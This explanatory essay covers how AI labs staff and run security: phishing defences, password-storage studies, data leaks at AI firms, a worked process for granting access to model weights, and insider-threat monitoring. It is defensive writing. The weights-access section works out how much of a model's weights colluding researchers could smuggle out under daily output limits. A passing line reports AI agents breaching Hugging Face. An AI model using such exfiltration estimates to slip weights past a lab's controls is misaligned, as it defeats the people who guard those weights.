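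### Defaults that need no vigilance

A safe default protects people who are tired, hurried or uninterested in security. Google's team recommends passkeys, which replace the password with a secret stored on the user's device and resist fake login pages as hardware security keys do. The team says that, largely because of defences like this, Google has not had to worry seriously about password phishing for nearly a decade. Google is describing its own success, but the claim is plausible given how passkeys work. Ho and colleagues conclude that hardware-based logins, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, would probably be a better use of money than training.

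Other defaults limit the damage a mistake can do. Google also recommends multi-party approval, which prevents one person from making a sensitive change alone. OpenAI has a tool that grants access for a limited time, so researchers lose access when the time runs out, even if they forget to give it back.

Secure defaults don't stop every attack. A passkey won't help if an attacker persuades an engineer to run a malicious command, and an approver who never reads requests adds only delay. Email filters also miss some attacks. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), even a 99.9% success rate could let through roughly 15,000 malicious ones. Some attacks will therefore reach staff whatever security tools the lab buys, and the lab needs staff to report them quickly.

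### Reporting without blame

One early report can be enough for a security team to remove a phishing message from every inbox and block the site it links to. The university staff whom Hydari and colleagues studied clicked on 12.5% of simulated messages and reported 5.6%. If clicks and reports arrived in random order, a report would come first about 31% of the time. Halving the click rate or doubling the reporting rate would raise this to 47%. Doubling the reporting rate looks much easier, because training has little effect on clicks. At the financial firm, somebody reported the message before anyone had clicked in 36% to 55% of cases, depending on the training group.

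Most reports come from a small group of people. University staff who had reported one message reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A lab can widen the group by providing a single button or chat channel, replying quickly and thanking people for false alarms. It also needs people to report their own mistakes. A researcher who has copied weights to the wrong machine should expect help deleting the copy, followed by a discussion of why it was so easy to make. A researcher who expects a reprimand may delete the file quietly, and nobody will check whether someone else took it first. A lab can still punish deliberate theft without discouraging honest reports.

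DORA (2022) found that culture predicted a software organisation's security practices better than any technical factor. Organisations with high trust and low blame were 1.6 times as likely as those with low trust and high blame to make above-average use of newer security practices. The researchers used a scale from the sociologist Ron Westrum, with organisations at one end that punish people who bring bad news and look for scapegoats after a failure. Organisations at the other end train people to bring bad news and investigate what went wrong. The result is a correlation from a survey, so well-run organisations may simply have both more trust and better security. It also concerns the adoption of security practices, not the number of break-ins.

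The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. If that holds for security, coding agents will spread a team's careless habits as readily as its careful ones.

Whether reporting works also depends on the response. In March 2016 John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email saying that his Gmail password had been stolen. Bloomfield recounts that Podesta was suspicious, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff about the message. One of them replied that it was legitimate, and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The IT team also supplied a safe link for changing the password, but Podesta or one of his staff apparently used the link in the forged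 email. Russian intelligence obtained about 60,000 messages. A passkey would probably have stopped the attack despite both mistakes.

### Leaders who follow the rules

Podesta's case also shows why senior people should not be exempt. Founders and research heads tend to have broad access and well-known names, so exempting them removes protection from some of the most attractive targets. If a lab's chief scientist uses the same kind of security key and waits for the same approvals as a new engineer, others can see that the lab takes its rules seriously. The chief scientist will also experience how frustrating the approvals are, and has the power to get them improved.

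Leaders can follow every security rule and still set a poor example by dismissing concerns. In Yudkowsky's second dialogue, the head of a drone company hears that someone might trick its drones into handing over money. He replies that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone. An employee who gets such an answer is unlikely to raise the next concern. The fictional expert concludes that no adviser could help the company while this man is in charge. That is probably too pessimistic about real managers, who sometimes change their minds after a near miss.

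### Where controls have to take over

Where a single mistake is enough to cause harm, as with logins, access to weights and changes to critical systems, a lab should assume that someone will eventually make it and build a technical control that limits the damage. People still need training to use these controls, but the phishing trials don't support treating training as the main defence. AI agents strengthen the case for technical controls, because an agent may follow written instructions but the lab cannot count on it to feel uneasy and ask a colleague. The limits on its access therefore have to hold even when it behaves unexpectedly.

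Labs have to rely more on culture where software cannot detect what is happening. No access system can stop indiscreet talk, or make someone mention that a recruiter has been asking strangely specific questions. Labs need people who know which facts are sensitive and feel comfortable speaking up. They also need those people to consult a security specialist while they are still planning a new experiment.

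Security controls also depend on culture, because researchers who find a control too slow will look for a way around it. If people start sharing an account to avoid a two-day wait for access, another training course is unlikely to stop them. The lab should close the shared account and cut the wait to an hour.

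## Where generalists given security tasks fall short

In a small lab, the job of closing a shared account and setting up a faster replacement often falls to a generalist, such as an infrastructure engineer or an operations manager. Much of this work suits them. An engineer who can run a computing cluster can also issue hardware keys to thirty colleagues. But a generalist may not know which attacks to prepare for, has another job to do, finds it hard to refuse a colleague, and often has nobody to check their work.

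### Programmers nobody asked for security

In a series of experiments, researchers at the University of Bonn tested how ordinary programmers handle a task that obviously involves security. Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, had 20 computer science students program the sign-up function of a social network. A follow-up, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, added another 20. To store a password safely, a program must add a salt, which is a random string that makes identical passwords produce different hashes, and then hash the result with a deliberately slow function.

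The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other half only that the study was about how easy certain programming tools are to use. None of the 20 students without the security instruction stored passwords securely, though two tried and gave up. Twelve of the 20 who received it achieved some level of security. Fifteen of the 28 students who failed said they would have done the job properly for a real employer.

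In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that excuse by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They paid 43 freelancers €100 or €200 each to finish the sign-up code for a sports photo-sharing website. The statistics exclude one freelancer who guessed that the job was a study. Of the 21 freelancers whose instructions mentioned secure storage, 13 submitted a first version with some security, compared with only 4 of the 21 whose instructions didn't mention it.

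*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) extended the comparison to 36 developers employed by companies. They submitted secure code more often than the students and chose better hash settings than either students or freelancers. Asking for security still made a significant difference, as did the framework, the ready-made code that the developers built on. One framework, Spring, included secure password storage that developers could switch on, while the other left them to build it. Among the students who attempted security and succeeded, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7 for quality, and scores with the other framework ranged from 2 to 6.

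The three groups are not strictly comparable. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, note that the company developers knew they were taking part in research, because it was unrealistic to hire them for a small job without saying so. This may not matter much, since Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the freelancer experiment openly in *Replication* and found no significant difference. But the researchers also recruited the groups in different ways, and the samples were small enough to miss moderate effects.

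A bigger limitation for a lab is that none of these experiments compared the programmers with security specialists, so they can't show how much better a specialist would have done. They do show that capable programmers often leave security out when nobody requests it. In a lab without a specialist, the person who should request it may not know it is needed.

### Security as a list of settings

Many of the freelancers who did try to protect the passwords chose methods that only looked secure. Eight used Base64, which writes data as plain letters and digits and which anyone can reverse without a key. One of the eight thought the result was "very tough to decrypt". Six used ordinary encryption, which anyone with the key can undo, and almost all of them built the key from the website's name.

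By the end, 29 of the 43 freelancers had stored the passwords as hashes, but nine of these scored one point out of seven because they had used MD5, an outdated function, without a salt. A computer can calculate MD5 so quickly that a thief with a copy of the database can try enormous numbers of guesses. One freelancer added MD5 in ten minutes and called the job "a piece of cake". Eleven of the 43 scored six points, the highest score.

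These programmers knew that passwords should be unreadable, but they only made them look that way. A security mindset would have helped them imagine a thief with a copy of the database and plenty of time, which they apparently did not do. Neither years of programming in Java nor having stored passwords before made a detectable difference, although the study could have detected only large effects.

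Self-assessments were also unreliable. Of the 30 freelancers who said they stored passwords securely even without instructions to do so, 14 had just submitted an insecure first version. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) similarly describes developers who stored passwords insecurely while believing they were following best practice. A lab director who asks a generalist whether the systems are secure may therefore get an answer that is honest and confident but wrong.

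The same thing can happen with a lab's whole security programme. An operations manager with a good checklist might encrypt every laptop, require security keys and install device-management software. None of this would reveal that an automated job on the cluster can read every checkpoint using a password that has not changed for two years. To find that, someone has to start from what a thief would want and work backwards.

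### Too little time and nobody to check

Security also takes time away from the work people consider their real job. At €100, 12 of 18 freelancers accepted the offer when it did not mention security, but only 11 of 31 did when it asked for secure storage. At €200, the rates were much closer, with 11 of 14 accepting without the security request and 14 of 20 with it. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add security. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the freelancers regarded security as extra work.

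An engineer at a lab can't charge colleagues for security work, so the time comes out of the engineer's other work. Suppose an infrastructure engineer has one eight-hour day a week for security and needs three hours to check the access requested for each new experiment. If the lab starts five experiments a week, the engineer can check two of them, which leaves three unchecked and only two hours for updating servers, reading logs and answering questions.

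Generalists also find it hard to refuse requests. If a senior researcher wants to copy weights to an unapproved machine, an operations manager can object, but may not be able to judge the researcher's claim that there is no other way to run the experiment. A specialist is more likely to know a safer way, which makes it much easier to refuse. However, a specialist who is junior to the researcher may still find it hard to refuse.

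The freelancer experiment also shows what happens when nobody qualified checks the work. The researchers acted like a client who knew little about security. If a freelancer stored passwords in plain text, they asked for secure storage, then accepted anything that looked roughly like a hash. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, six replied with Base64 or reversible encryption, eight with fast, unsalted hashes, and four with a strong method. A generalist reviewing another generalist's work could easily make the same mistake, catching the plain text but approving the 14 weak replacements.

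Reviewers may not think to look for security flaws. Naiakshina and colleagues describe a separate study in which 44 freelancers reviewed code that stored passwords insecurely. The results on security awareness and the effect of prompting were similar to those from the programming tasks. Review therefore helps most when the reviewer knows what to look for or has clear instructions from someone who does.

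### Three exposures at AI organisations

Wiz, which sells cloud security products, discovered some of the best-documented leaks from AI organisations. It has a commercial reason to publicise them, but the organisations could check the technical findings. It is much harder to tell from these cases whether generalists were to blame.

Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes a leak that Wiz reported in June 2023. To share image-recognition models, the researchers posted a download link on GitHub, where programmers publish code. Microsoft's cloud service let a link's creator choose what it opened, what visitors could do and when it expired, but this link opened an entire storage account and gave visitors full control. The account included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. An attacker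 could also have planted malicious code in the models other people were downloading.

The link first appeared in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021. When that date came, someone extended it to 2051, missing a chance to notice the problem. A checklist would probably not have helped. The storage account still appeared completely private on inspection, so the researchers could have followed a rule that all storage must be private and still shared everything in the account. Administrators also had no central record of such links.

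But Microsoft has a large security department, so a lack of specialists does not explain the leak. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that its scanning system had detected the link but that the company had wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Microsoft revoked the link two days after Wiz's report and said the leak had exposed no customer data. The case shows that AI researchers can make a serious configuration error and that a specialist team can miss it. It does not show how many similar errors the team had caught.

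DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a more basic mistake by leaving a database open to the internet without a password. Wiz found it in January 2025 within minutes of starting to examine the company's internet-facing systems. It had listed about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and checked them for unusual open connections. The database contained more than a million log entries, including chat history and secret keys, and visitors could run their own commands on it. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it.

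Wiz published nothing about DeepSeek's staffing, so we can't tell whether anyone competent was in charge of security. The logs dated from 6 January, so the database may have been open for only a few weeks. Still, a regular outside scan is a fairly simple precaution that would probably have found it. A generalist could run one if they knew such scans existed and had time to act on the results.

For its *Exposure Report* in November 2025, Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except a few with no presence there. 65% of these companies had leaked at least one verified secret, such as a key that lets a program use a paid service. The search covered old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal projects. At one company, a key in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models.

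A search this thorough will find leaks at many companies whose staff are generally careful. The smallest company with a leak had 14 members on GitHub and no public code of its own. If each member independently has a 5% chance of ever having published a secret, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them has. Wiz suggested that a company with 28 members, 60 public code repositories and no leak probably managed its secrets well. That may be right, but with the same 5% chance per person, 24% of companies that size would have no leak through luck alone.

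Wiz did not compare AI companies with other firms, or companies that had security teams with those that did not, so its 65% figure can't show how much a specialist would have helped. How companies handled its warnings about the leaks reveals more about how they assign security work. Almost half of the warnings failed to reach the company or received no response, and many companies had no official channel for them. Some employees may have mistaken a message from a security vendor for a sales pitch. Even so, reading such messages takes little expertise, and a generalist can do it well if it is clearly part of their job.

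### Apollo Research's search for a specialist

Apollo Research, a small organisation in London, tests frontier models for scheming, in which a model hides its misaligned aims from people. Its job advertisements from 2026 show that it gradually decided it needed more security expertise.

At the start of the year, a fractional CISO at Apollo Research handled certification, threat modelling and relations with the AI companies Apollo works with. The engineering team looked after infrastructure and secure software. Apollo wanted someone to take on the daily work in between. Its job advert, *Security Operations Engineer*, was online by early February and offered £70,000 to £105,000 to someone with at least three years' experience. The engineer would join the operations team and report to the chief operating officer. They would manage laptops and Google accounts, decide how staff could use AI tools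 and run the first company-wide security training.

Apollo Research was still advertising this job at the end of February, but in early March it began looking for someone more senior. The *Principal Security Engineer* advert offered £130,000 to £200,000 and called for at least seven years' experience. The engineer would be responsible for the whole security programme, sit in the engineering team and report to the chief executive. *Apollo Research is hiring our first Senior Security Engineer* (Joping, 2026) announced the post on 11 March as the organisation's first full-time security hire.

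The fractional CISO stayed on, but the new engineer would take over as the main contact for partner companies' security teams, set the roadmap and assess risks. Apollo evidently wanted someone who was there every day to make these decisions. The engineer would also manage the Google accounts, so the role was not purely strategic.

Apollo said its security existed to maintain its partners' trust and enable its research, but it did not explain why it had made the job more senior. Perhaps partners were asking questions that a part-time chief had no time to answer, or the first advertisement had not attracted the right people. Nothing in the advertisements suggests that a break-in prompted the change, so the change is better evidence of what a small organisation came to want than of its earlier arrangement failing.

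Apollo Research's search for its first dedicated security hire seems to have been slow, as it was still advertising the post in mid-August. Later that month, Apollo's *Security Engineer* advertised for several engineers to join a combined infrastructure and security team led by Rusheb Shah, whom the earlier advertisements had listed among the infrastructure staff. It is unclear whether anyone had taken the senior post, but engineers with other duties were evidently still central to Apollo's security.

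By then Apollo was also selling a product that monitors coding agents, and its own team's AI agents were processing around 400 billion tokens a month. Apollo wanted "security practitioners who can learn the AI safety context" and explicitly ruled out AI safety researchers who would need to learn security. This suggests fairly clearly that Apollo, a small research organisation full of capable people, thought AI safety was easier to learn on the job than security.

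### Fractional CISOs and contractors

A fractional CISO gives a small lab experience it could not afford full-time. The CISO can draw up a threat model, decide which weaknesses to fix first and tell engineers what to build. The Bonn experiments suggest that telling engineers what to build is valuable, since a clear request for security changed what programmers did. An experienced outsider can also review the results and recognise a bad method that looks like a good one.

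A drawback of a fractional CISO is limited availability. Someone who works one eight-hour day a week is on duty for about 5% of the week, compared with 24% for a full-time employee on a 40-hour week. The full-time employee will also hear about a new experiment over lunch, while the fractional CISO may learn of it after it has started. The lab therefore needs a named employee who notices such changes and has permission to call the CISO between visits.

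Outsiders may also misunderstand what the lab is trying to protect. Jarrah Bloomfield recalls contractors who warned a mission-driven company's staff against losing sales, even though they had heard its real motives explained clearly. Bloomfield thinks they struggled to believe this company because companies often profess a mission while caring more about money. The contractors defaulted to the kind of policy that reassures customers.

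In another case, Bloomfield asked the CISO of a large technology company how AI startups should deal with the theft of powerful models. One of the CISO's suggestions was to buy cyber insurance. Insurance might compensate the lab, but it would not help people whom a foreign state manipulated using the stolen model. When Bloomfield raised this, the CISO first replied that nobody could sue the lab over it, then agreed. Bloomfield thought the CISO was simply not used to considering harm beyond the company. Many companies and security professionals also don't try to defend against states, which could be a serious omission for a lab with valuable weights.

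These two anecdotes come from one person, and Bloomfield accepts that other contractors may do better. Bloomfield thinks they can work well on specific technical jobs that need expertise but little judgement about the mission, such as deploying a security product. A lab could reasonably hire a contractor to set up device management but leave decisions about who may read its weights to people who understand the research.

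Some firms offer to run a client's entire security practice and later help it hire permanent staff. This partly solves the problem that a lab without security expertise can't easily recognise a good candidate, but the lab still has to choose the firm with the same limited knowledge.

### The case for strong generalists

Bloomfield also warns against hiring too many security specialists. Bloomfield thinks an organisation with an IT team and one specialist is likely to be more secure than one with a security team and no other technologists. Experienced technologists know the fundamentals and can build reliable systems that are easy to secure, and Bloomfield admits to being worse at this than they are.

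A security specialist can explain that every server needs its security updates within a week, and a good infrastructure engineer can automate those updates, test that experiments still run afterwards and replace a server that fails. A lab with only specialists may end up with a thorough list of weaknesses but nobody able to fix them without breaking the research systems.

The argument rests on Bloomfield's experience, not on measurements. The comparison is also rather extreme, because an AI lab will nearly always have some engineers. The argument is most useful for deciding whom to hire next. A lab whose servers nobody maintains may gain more from an infrastructure engineer than from a second security specialist. But Bloomfield's preferred organisation still includes one specialist, so the argument does not support leaving all security work to the IT team.

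The password experiments fit this view quite well. The students did best when someone asked for security and their tools already included a sound way to implement it. A single specialist can make the right requests and choose the tools, while engineers do most of the building. This arrangement becomes fragile if the specialist is ill, leaves or makes a mistake that the engineers can't recognise.

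### How far AI tools close the gap

AI tools now offer generalists some of the security knowledge they lack. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman asked ChatGPT to assess the security of his personal website. In *The Defender's Window*, he reports that it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. For example, attackers could forge emails from his address, the site used an insecure version of a common code library, and part of the connection between his two hosting services was unencrypted.

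ChatGPT then fixed the issues in an hour. It changed settings through his browser, removed the old library and moved the site to a different host. Brockman is an experienced technologist, but he was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings and would not have known offhand how to configure them. He could make a general request without naming a particular attack, which makes such a tool far more useful to a generalist than a manual they would have to know how to search.

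Brockman's company sells the tool, and he does not report an independent check of what it missed. He thought many of the 13 issues were probably harmless on their own. His site was very simple, with no users to manage and no secret research. On a lab's cluster, an AI tool can list every account that can read the checkpoints, but someone has to tell it which accounts should have that access. The answer depends on the lab's threat model and on what each experiment is for.

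Someone must also decide what to do with the findings. Microsoft's scanner found the overly permissive link, but the company dismissed the alert. Brockman recommends that organisations start with agents that can only read systems and suggest actions, while people make every decision, and that they keep human review for consequential changes. A generalist can follow this advice but may approve a poor fix because it looks reasonable, as the imaginary client did with fast hashes. A second AI review could catch some of these errors, though it may miss the same ones as the first.

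Using AI to write code has so far brought its own problems. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), the security vendor GitGuardian found that AI-assisted changes to public code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of changes by human developers in 2025. The tools may not have caused the difference, since people who rely heavily on AI may be less experienced or work more often on projects that need secret keys. The figure also concerns writing code, while Brockman used AI to review a system, and the tools have improved since 2025.

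A lab probably should not assume that its coding agents will take care of security without being asked. The lab can have a separate agent review changes for security and use an automatic scanner to block any that contain a secret. A generalist can set up both, ideally with a specialist checking the rules and deciding who may override them.

AI can also save a generalist time and help them explain a risk to colleagues. If a researcher wants to start an experiment before its access controls are ready, an engineer can use an AI tool to show how an intruder might reach the model weights and to propose a safer set-up. If the researcher still refuses to wait, the engineer needs a manager who will back the delay.

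## What a dedicated security lead and team do

A dedicated security lead can prevent many of these arguments by agreeing with managers which assets need which protection, and by building the controls early so that experiments rarely have to wait for them. The work follows a fairly natural order, because a lab has to know where the copies of its assets are before it can protect them, and which attackers it is concerned about before it can rank its weaknesses.

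### From inventory to priorities

The lead starts by listing what the lab holds, where every copy is and who can access it. For model weights, the list covers training checkpoints, backups, fine-tuned versions and copies at other companies. In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared its unreleased weights only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The safety of those weights therefore depended on both companies' security.

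The inventory also has to cover outside services, which a list of the lab's own servers would leave out. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese commentary on hiring at the labs, describes a test by Cathedral, a security firm taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral attacked only the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT. In under 12 hours, its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the test had reached only a limited set of systems, and no weights or code.

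Next the lead writes the threat model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed their scale to show what it would take to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker, and they leave the choice of both to each lab. The security lead has to get the lab's leaders to make that choice and to admit which attackers they will not try to stop. A small nonprofit might reasonably plan for criminals and dishonest insiders but not for a top-priority operation by a foreign state. If it doesn't tell its partners this, they may send it material that it can't protect.

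The lead can then rank the gaps. A simple method is to multiply the yearly chance that someone exploits a gap by the loss this would cause, then divide by the time needed to close it. The figures below are invented and assume closing a gap removes all of its risk.

| Gap | Yearly chance | Loss | Work | Expected loss avoided per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old password that opens every checkpoint | 4% | $50 million | 2 weeks | $1 million |
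| Staff email without security keys | 20% | $2 million | 1 week | $400,000 |
| Office door that visitors can walk through | 1% | $10 million | 4 weeks | $25,000 |

The percentages in a real ranking are mostly guesses. If the true chance for the old password were 1%, its score would fall to $250,000 and the security keys would come first. The lead doesn't need to worry much about the order of these two jobs, because together they take three weeks and the door comes last either way.

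A more serious flaw is that the method treats the gaps as separate. If the same checkpoints also sit in a forgotten backup, an intruder who finds the password changed may take the backup instead, so the lead should count the two fixes as one job. The method also favours quick repairs, so a lead who always picks the best return per week may never get round to slower work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may one day need the highest levels of protection to start planning their buildings, personnel programmes and supplier checks now, because these can take years.

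### Controls that fit the research

One person can do most of this planning, but the work that follows soon needs more people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one specialist at a desk day and night takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A small lab can get by with staff who take turns answering alarms from home, or pay an outside service to keep watch at night.

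The security lead can't review every experiment, so the lab needs a simple rule for which designs a specialist reviews. A project that uses unreleased weights or opens a new connection to the outside might need a review, while one that reuses an approved set-up goes ahead without it. The review should happen while the design is still a sketch, because splitting one storage account into two is easy then and much harder once fifty experiments depend on it.

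Security specialists can do damage if they don't understand how researchers work. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, OpenAI now blocks every internet connection that nobody has explicitly authorised. This is a good defence against theft, since an intruder who reaches the model weights still has to get them out. But experiments routinely download code libraries and datasets. A specialist who switched on such a rule without knowing this could stop much of a lab's work in a morning, and researchers would probably start carrying files on laptops. A better-informed specialist would record the cluster's normal connections for a couple of weeks, approve the ones researchers need, and only then block the rest.

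### One request for model weights

Suppose a researcher asks for an unreleased model's weights to study how the model represents false statements. RAND, Google and OpenAI describe the main controls used in this example.

The researcher's request lists the model version, the experiment, the people involved and the time needed, say 14 days. A security engineer first asks whether the researcher needs to read the weights file at all. RAND (2024) points out that most uses of weights don't require free access to the full file, so a lab can offer an interface that resists copying. This researcher only needs activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The interface can run the researcher's code where the weights are stored and return only the activations. An engineer who didn't know what activations were might have refused the request or handed over the whole file.

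The interface also needs a limit on output, because malicious code could smuggle out the weights disguised as results. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, a researcher could take out 280 gigabytes in 14 days. That is 14% of the file, or 56% if the researcher first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. Two researchers working together could take the whole compressed file. The engineer asks how much output the experiment produces, learns that it is about 2 gigabytes a day, and sets the limit at 3. Two colluding researchers could then take 84 gigabytes in 14 days, about 17% of the compressed file.

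Two people then approve the request. The research manager confirms that the experiment needs this particular model, and the security engineer confirms that the set-up is sound. Because they check different things, neither can simply rely on the other's check.

The access system now issues a credential that works only with the researcher's security key, on an approved machine, for 14 days. If the researcher uses a coding agent, the agent gets its own narrower credential, so the logs show which of them did what. The system records every session and alerts the engineer on call if the output comes close to the limit.

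On the sixth day, the researcher finds that the experiment needs small changes to the weights, which the interface doesn't allow. Adding the feature would take a month, so the researcher asks for a full copy of the weights on a separate cluster. The lab can refuse, wait for the feature, or grant a risk acceptance, in which someone with the authority to do so records a decision to leave a known weakness in place. The security lead writes down the weakness, who might exploit it, the temporary safeguards (such as cutting the cluster off from the internet) and an end date. The head of research, who wants the result and would have to answer for a theft, signs or declines.

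The end date is the most important part of a risk acceptance. At Microsoft, a link exposed 38 terabytes of data, and someone had extended its expiry date to 2051. If the link had required a risk acceptance, that person would have had to explain to someone senior why it should stay open for another three decades.

The credential expires after 14 days. An engineer then looks for what the experiment left behind, including altered versions of the model, temporary files and the copy on the separate cluster. The engineer deletes each item or adds it to the inventory with a new owner. If the researcher needs more time, they apply again, and a renewal with no changes might take a few minutes.

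Letting access expire does not recover a copy of a model that has already leaked. By 2024, RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had leaked permanently, citing press reports about Mistral and Meta. Checks before granting access therefore matter more than removing it afterwards.

If a lab's security team gets 40 requests for approval a month and each holds up a researcher for two days, the lab loses 80 days of research a month, or roughly four full-time researchers. But many requests will be nearly identical. If the security lead approves a standard set-up in advance and 30 of the 40 requests fit it, the loss falls to 20 days. A good security team spends much of its effort finding such patterns, which a team has little reason to do if it judges itself by how many requests it refuses.

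### Testing the defences and reporting to leaders

The lead also has to find out whether the controls work. In one simple test, an engineer tries to copy a dummy file as large as the weights out of the cluster, and the lead measures how long it takes anyone to notice. If nobody reports it within a day, nobody is reading the logs.

Outsiders can find faults that the people who built a system overlook. According to RAND's newsletter, one step labs can take right away is an exercise in which a third party imitates a likely attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked standards for the most demanding exercises of this kind second among the field's most cost-effective priorities. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells such exercises and helped to design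 the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but the exact ranking deserves some caution. Cathedral's success against Anthropic's suppliers is stronger evidence for outside testing, though it is a single case.

The lead then tells the lab's leaders what is still wrong and what it would take to fix it. Useful measures include how many people can read the weights, how long accounts stay open after someone leaves, and how many risk acceptances have passed their end date. The number of attacks blocked is less useful because it mostly reflects how many automated scans hit any company on the internet. If 60 people have access to the weights and only 15 used it in the last three months, managers can revoke access for the other 45 the same day. RAND also includes cutting the number of authorised people among its immediate recommendations.

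### How OpenAI's security posts multiplied

Matt Knight became OpenAI's first security hire in 2020, when it was a small research lab preparing to launch GPT-3 and an experimental service for developers. When he announced his departure on 26 January 2026, the security programme protected a platform with hundreds of millions of users, according to Storyboard18 (2026). In his last years there, Knight also led work on security products, which ended with the launch of Aardvark, a project that uses AI to strengthen software defences.

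By then OpenAI had split the top security job. In 2024 it hired Dane Stuckey after his more than six years as CISO of the data analytics company Palantir. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* describes him as working alongside Knight, the head of security. Storyboard18 reports that Knight was CISO when he left in 2026, but this is probably a mistake. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Aristedes Mahairas became global head of corporate security in August 2025, after nearly 24 years at the FBI.

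OpenAI appointed an outside CISO about four years after its first security hire, and added an executive from law enforcement less than a year after that. The timing may partly reflect who was available. But the later appointments also suggest that the work had become too broad for one person, since someone who has spent a career securing networks may know little about how a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer.

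The big labs also turned to former intelligence chiefs for advice and oversight. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The next year, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council. Its members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Such people can ask managers hard questions and may know whom to call in government, but a lab still needs staff, such as Anthropic's deputy CISO, Jason Clinton, to run its access system.

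### Finding insiders

Insider-risk work usually begins before someone joins. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. According to Constantin, the filing also warned of states and competitors putting pressure on staff after they join. TechRadar's *A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline* describes how AI makes false applications easier, since it can write the documents and supply answers during a live remote interview. An in-person interview and a call to a former employer, on a number the candidate did not provide, would defeat many of these attempts.

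Some experts want much more extensive vetting. Huxiu cites Verkada's security chief, a former US assistant secretary of state, who recommends that companies with national security work examine candidates' finances and social media, use lie detectors where necessary, and repeat the financial checks during employment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve government-standard vetting for levels 4 and 5, where they think labs may need government help. Gekker and colleagues want vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI. This seems more sensible than copying the clearance system, which Thiergart thought too slow for companies with many foreign staff.

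Vetting also goes out of date. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* reports that the US Justice Department indicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024 for stealing AI secrets and traced the thefts back to 2021. Someone who was honest when hired may later run into debt, fall out with a manager or receive a threat against relatives abroad. Labs therefore continue to monitor staff after they join. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a formal insider-threat programme from level 3 upwards.

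Much of the monitoring relies on software that learns what each person normally does and raises an alert when this changes, such as when an engineer who usually opens ten documents a day suddenly opens 800. TechRadar's title points to a weakness of this method, which is that a spy who starts collecting documents in the first week has no record of normal behaviour to compare against. The lab can compare the newcomer with others in the same job instead, but researchers' work varies so much that this comparison is rough. Least privilege works better here because it limits what a spy can take even if nobody has noticed anything odd.

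False alarms are an even bigger problem. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, two of whom are stealing secrets, and its monitoring would flag 90% of thieves and 1% of honest people in a year. On average, it would flag about 20 honest people and 1.8 thieves, so only about one in twelve of those flagged would be guilty. The security team therefore has good reason to investigate an alert further before confronting anyone.

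This is why labs employ investigators as well as software. OpenAI's recent advertisement for a senior investigator, as Huxiu summarises it, describes complex cases that last for months and draw on logs, access records, public information and interviews. The investigator works with the legal, personnel and IT departments, and with the police if necessary. Many alerts will have an ordinary explanation, such as a new project or a changed job, which a manager could quickly provide. Anthropic's investigators also look into outside threats to employees. This can make the programme easier for staff to accept, because an employee being blackmailed by a foreign agent needs someone at work who will help.

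Investigations can still badly damage trust. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Huxiu, security staff investigating a leak looked at the researchers' personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three denied leaking anything and wrote in an open letter that sudden dismissals were destroying the openness OpenAI had once valued. OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right because the messages no longer exist.

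Whatever happened there, colleagues who read about it may become more cautious about talking to outsiders, including people they could properly consult about safety. A lab can reduce this damage by publishing its rules in advance, stating when it will ask to see a personal device, and having someone other than the investigator decide the outcome. It also needs a protected way for staff to raise concerns, which helps investigators distinguish a worried employee from someone stealing from the lab.

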